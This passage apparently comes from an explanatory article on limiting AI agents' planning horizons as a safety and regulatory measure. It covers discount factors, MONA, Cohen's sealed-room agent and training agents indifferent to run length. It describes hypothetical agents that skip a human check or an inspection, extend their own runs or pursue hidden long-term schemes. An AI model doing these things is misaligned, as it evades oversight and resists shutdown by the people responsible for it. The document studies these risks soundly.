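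The law would have to define which systems are capable enough to be covered. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen suggested using lists of dangerous capabilities and the amount of computation used in training, which he called a crude measure. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects them to act roughly as people would. He accepted that the ban would cover some safe agents. He said that some long-term planners could be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build those reliably.

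The amount of computation used to train a system does not show how far ahead it plans, so regulators would also need to examine what its developers trained it to do. Today's language models are awkward cases because developers first train them to imitate text and then use reinforcement learning. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily than an agent's goals, but an agent can start something with lasting effects in very few actions.

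Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, still lists short horizons among the possible remedies, along with imitating people and making agents pessimistic. He thinks all of these unavoidably reduce what a system can do, and that countries will therefore have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. If he is right about the reduced capability, a limit that only one country enforces would mostly move AI development elsewhere.

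### What short-sighted agents get wrong

Many useful jobs, such as developing a drug or maintaining a bridge, take a long time to produce benefits. An agent that ignores distant results will do these jobs badly unless someone rewards it for each stage.

A short horizon can also cause harm. Suppose an agent running a factory can save 10 units now by skipping an inspection, but skipping it will cause 1,000 units of damage 500 steps later. With γ at 0.999, the agent counts the damage as 606 units and carries out the inspection. With γ at 0.99, it counts the damage as only 6.6 units and skips the inspection. The agent may predict the damage accurately in both cases.

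An impatient agent also loses more by waiting for supervision. If it has to wait 100 steps for a person to check its work, a γ of 0.99 reduces the value of its reward by 63%. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to skip the check unless doing so brings a large, prompt penalty. Threats of later punishment have little effect on such an agent, just as they fail to keep an impatient player cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

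#### Training does not settle what the agent cares about

The γ used in training determines which behaviour is reinforced, but the finished agent may have a different horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Developers train these models on text by people who plan for decades, and the models could keep the habit of planning far ahead even if every later reward is immediate. MONA even encourages far-sighted behaviour, because the overseer approves of actions that will help later. MONA removes one incentive for hidden long-term schemes, but Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that it prevents an agent from having long-term aims.

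Rios-Sialer and colleagues think developers should control a model's time preference explicitly instead of leaving it to emerge from training. They suggest monitoring the model's internal activity while it works and intervening if its preference drifts. Their evidence comes mainly from one small model, so this approach is not yet a reliable safeguard.

### Predicting, caring and running

"Short-sighted" can describe three different limits, and a designer can set each of them separately.

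| What the designer limits | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the agent predicts | Give it a model of the world that covers only the next hour | It causes later harm that it cannot foresee |
| How far ahead the agent cares | Use a γ of zero, or count only rewards within the current task | It foresees later harm and ignores it |
| How long the agent runs | Shut it down after each task | It spends its short run on a goal decades away |

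Cohen has designed an agent that predicts far ahead but pursues only short-term reward. It works in a sealed room with one person, and its reward depends only on the current session. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent may predict how its advice will affect the world, but those effects cannot change its reward. Because each session has a fixed end, the agent also avoids the endless postponement that Lattimore and Hutter found in agents with a fixed look-ahead. Cohen admits that many businesses would find such an agent inconvenient because it could not interact with the economy quickly.

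Limiting how long an agent runs is less reliable if the agent cares about what happens afterwards, since it then has a reason to extend its run or arrange for others to continue its work. To try to remove the motive for extending the run, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, while doing as well as possible within whatever length they got. Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal. If a short run is worth 1 unit and a long one 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 units, instead of the 100 it would get by always choosing the long run.

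That loss arises only when the agent controls the length of its run. If people control it, they can extend any run that is going well. They can also let the agent predict as far ahead as it can and ask it to report delayed harms, while rewarding it only for the current task and for steps they approve. People are then responsible for weighing the long-term effects, so this arrangement is safe only while they can understand what the agent tells them and have reason to believe it.
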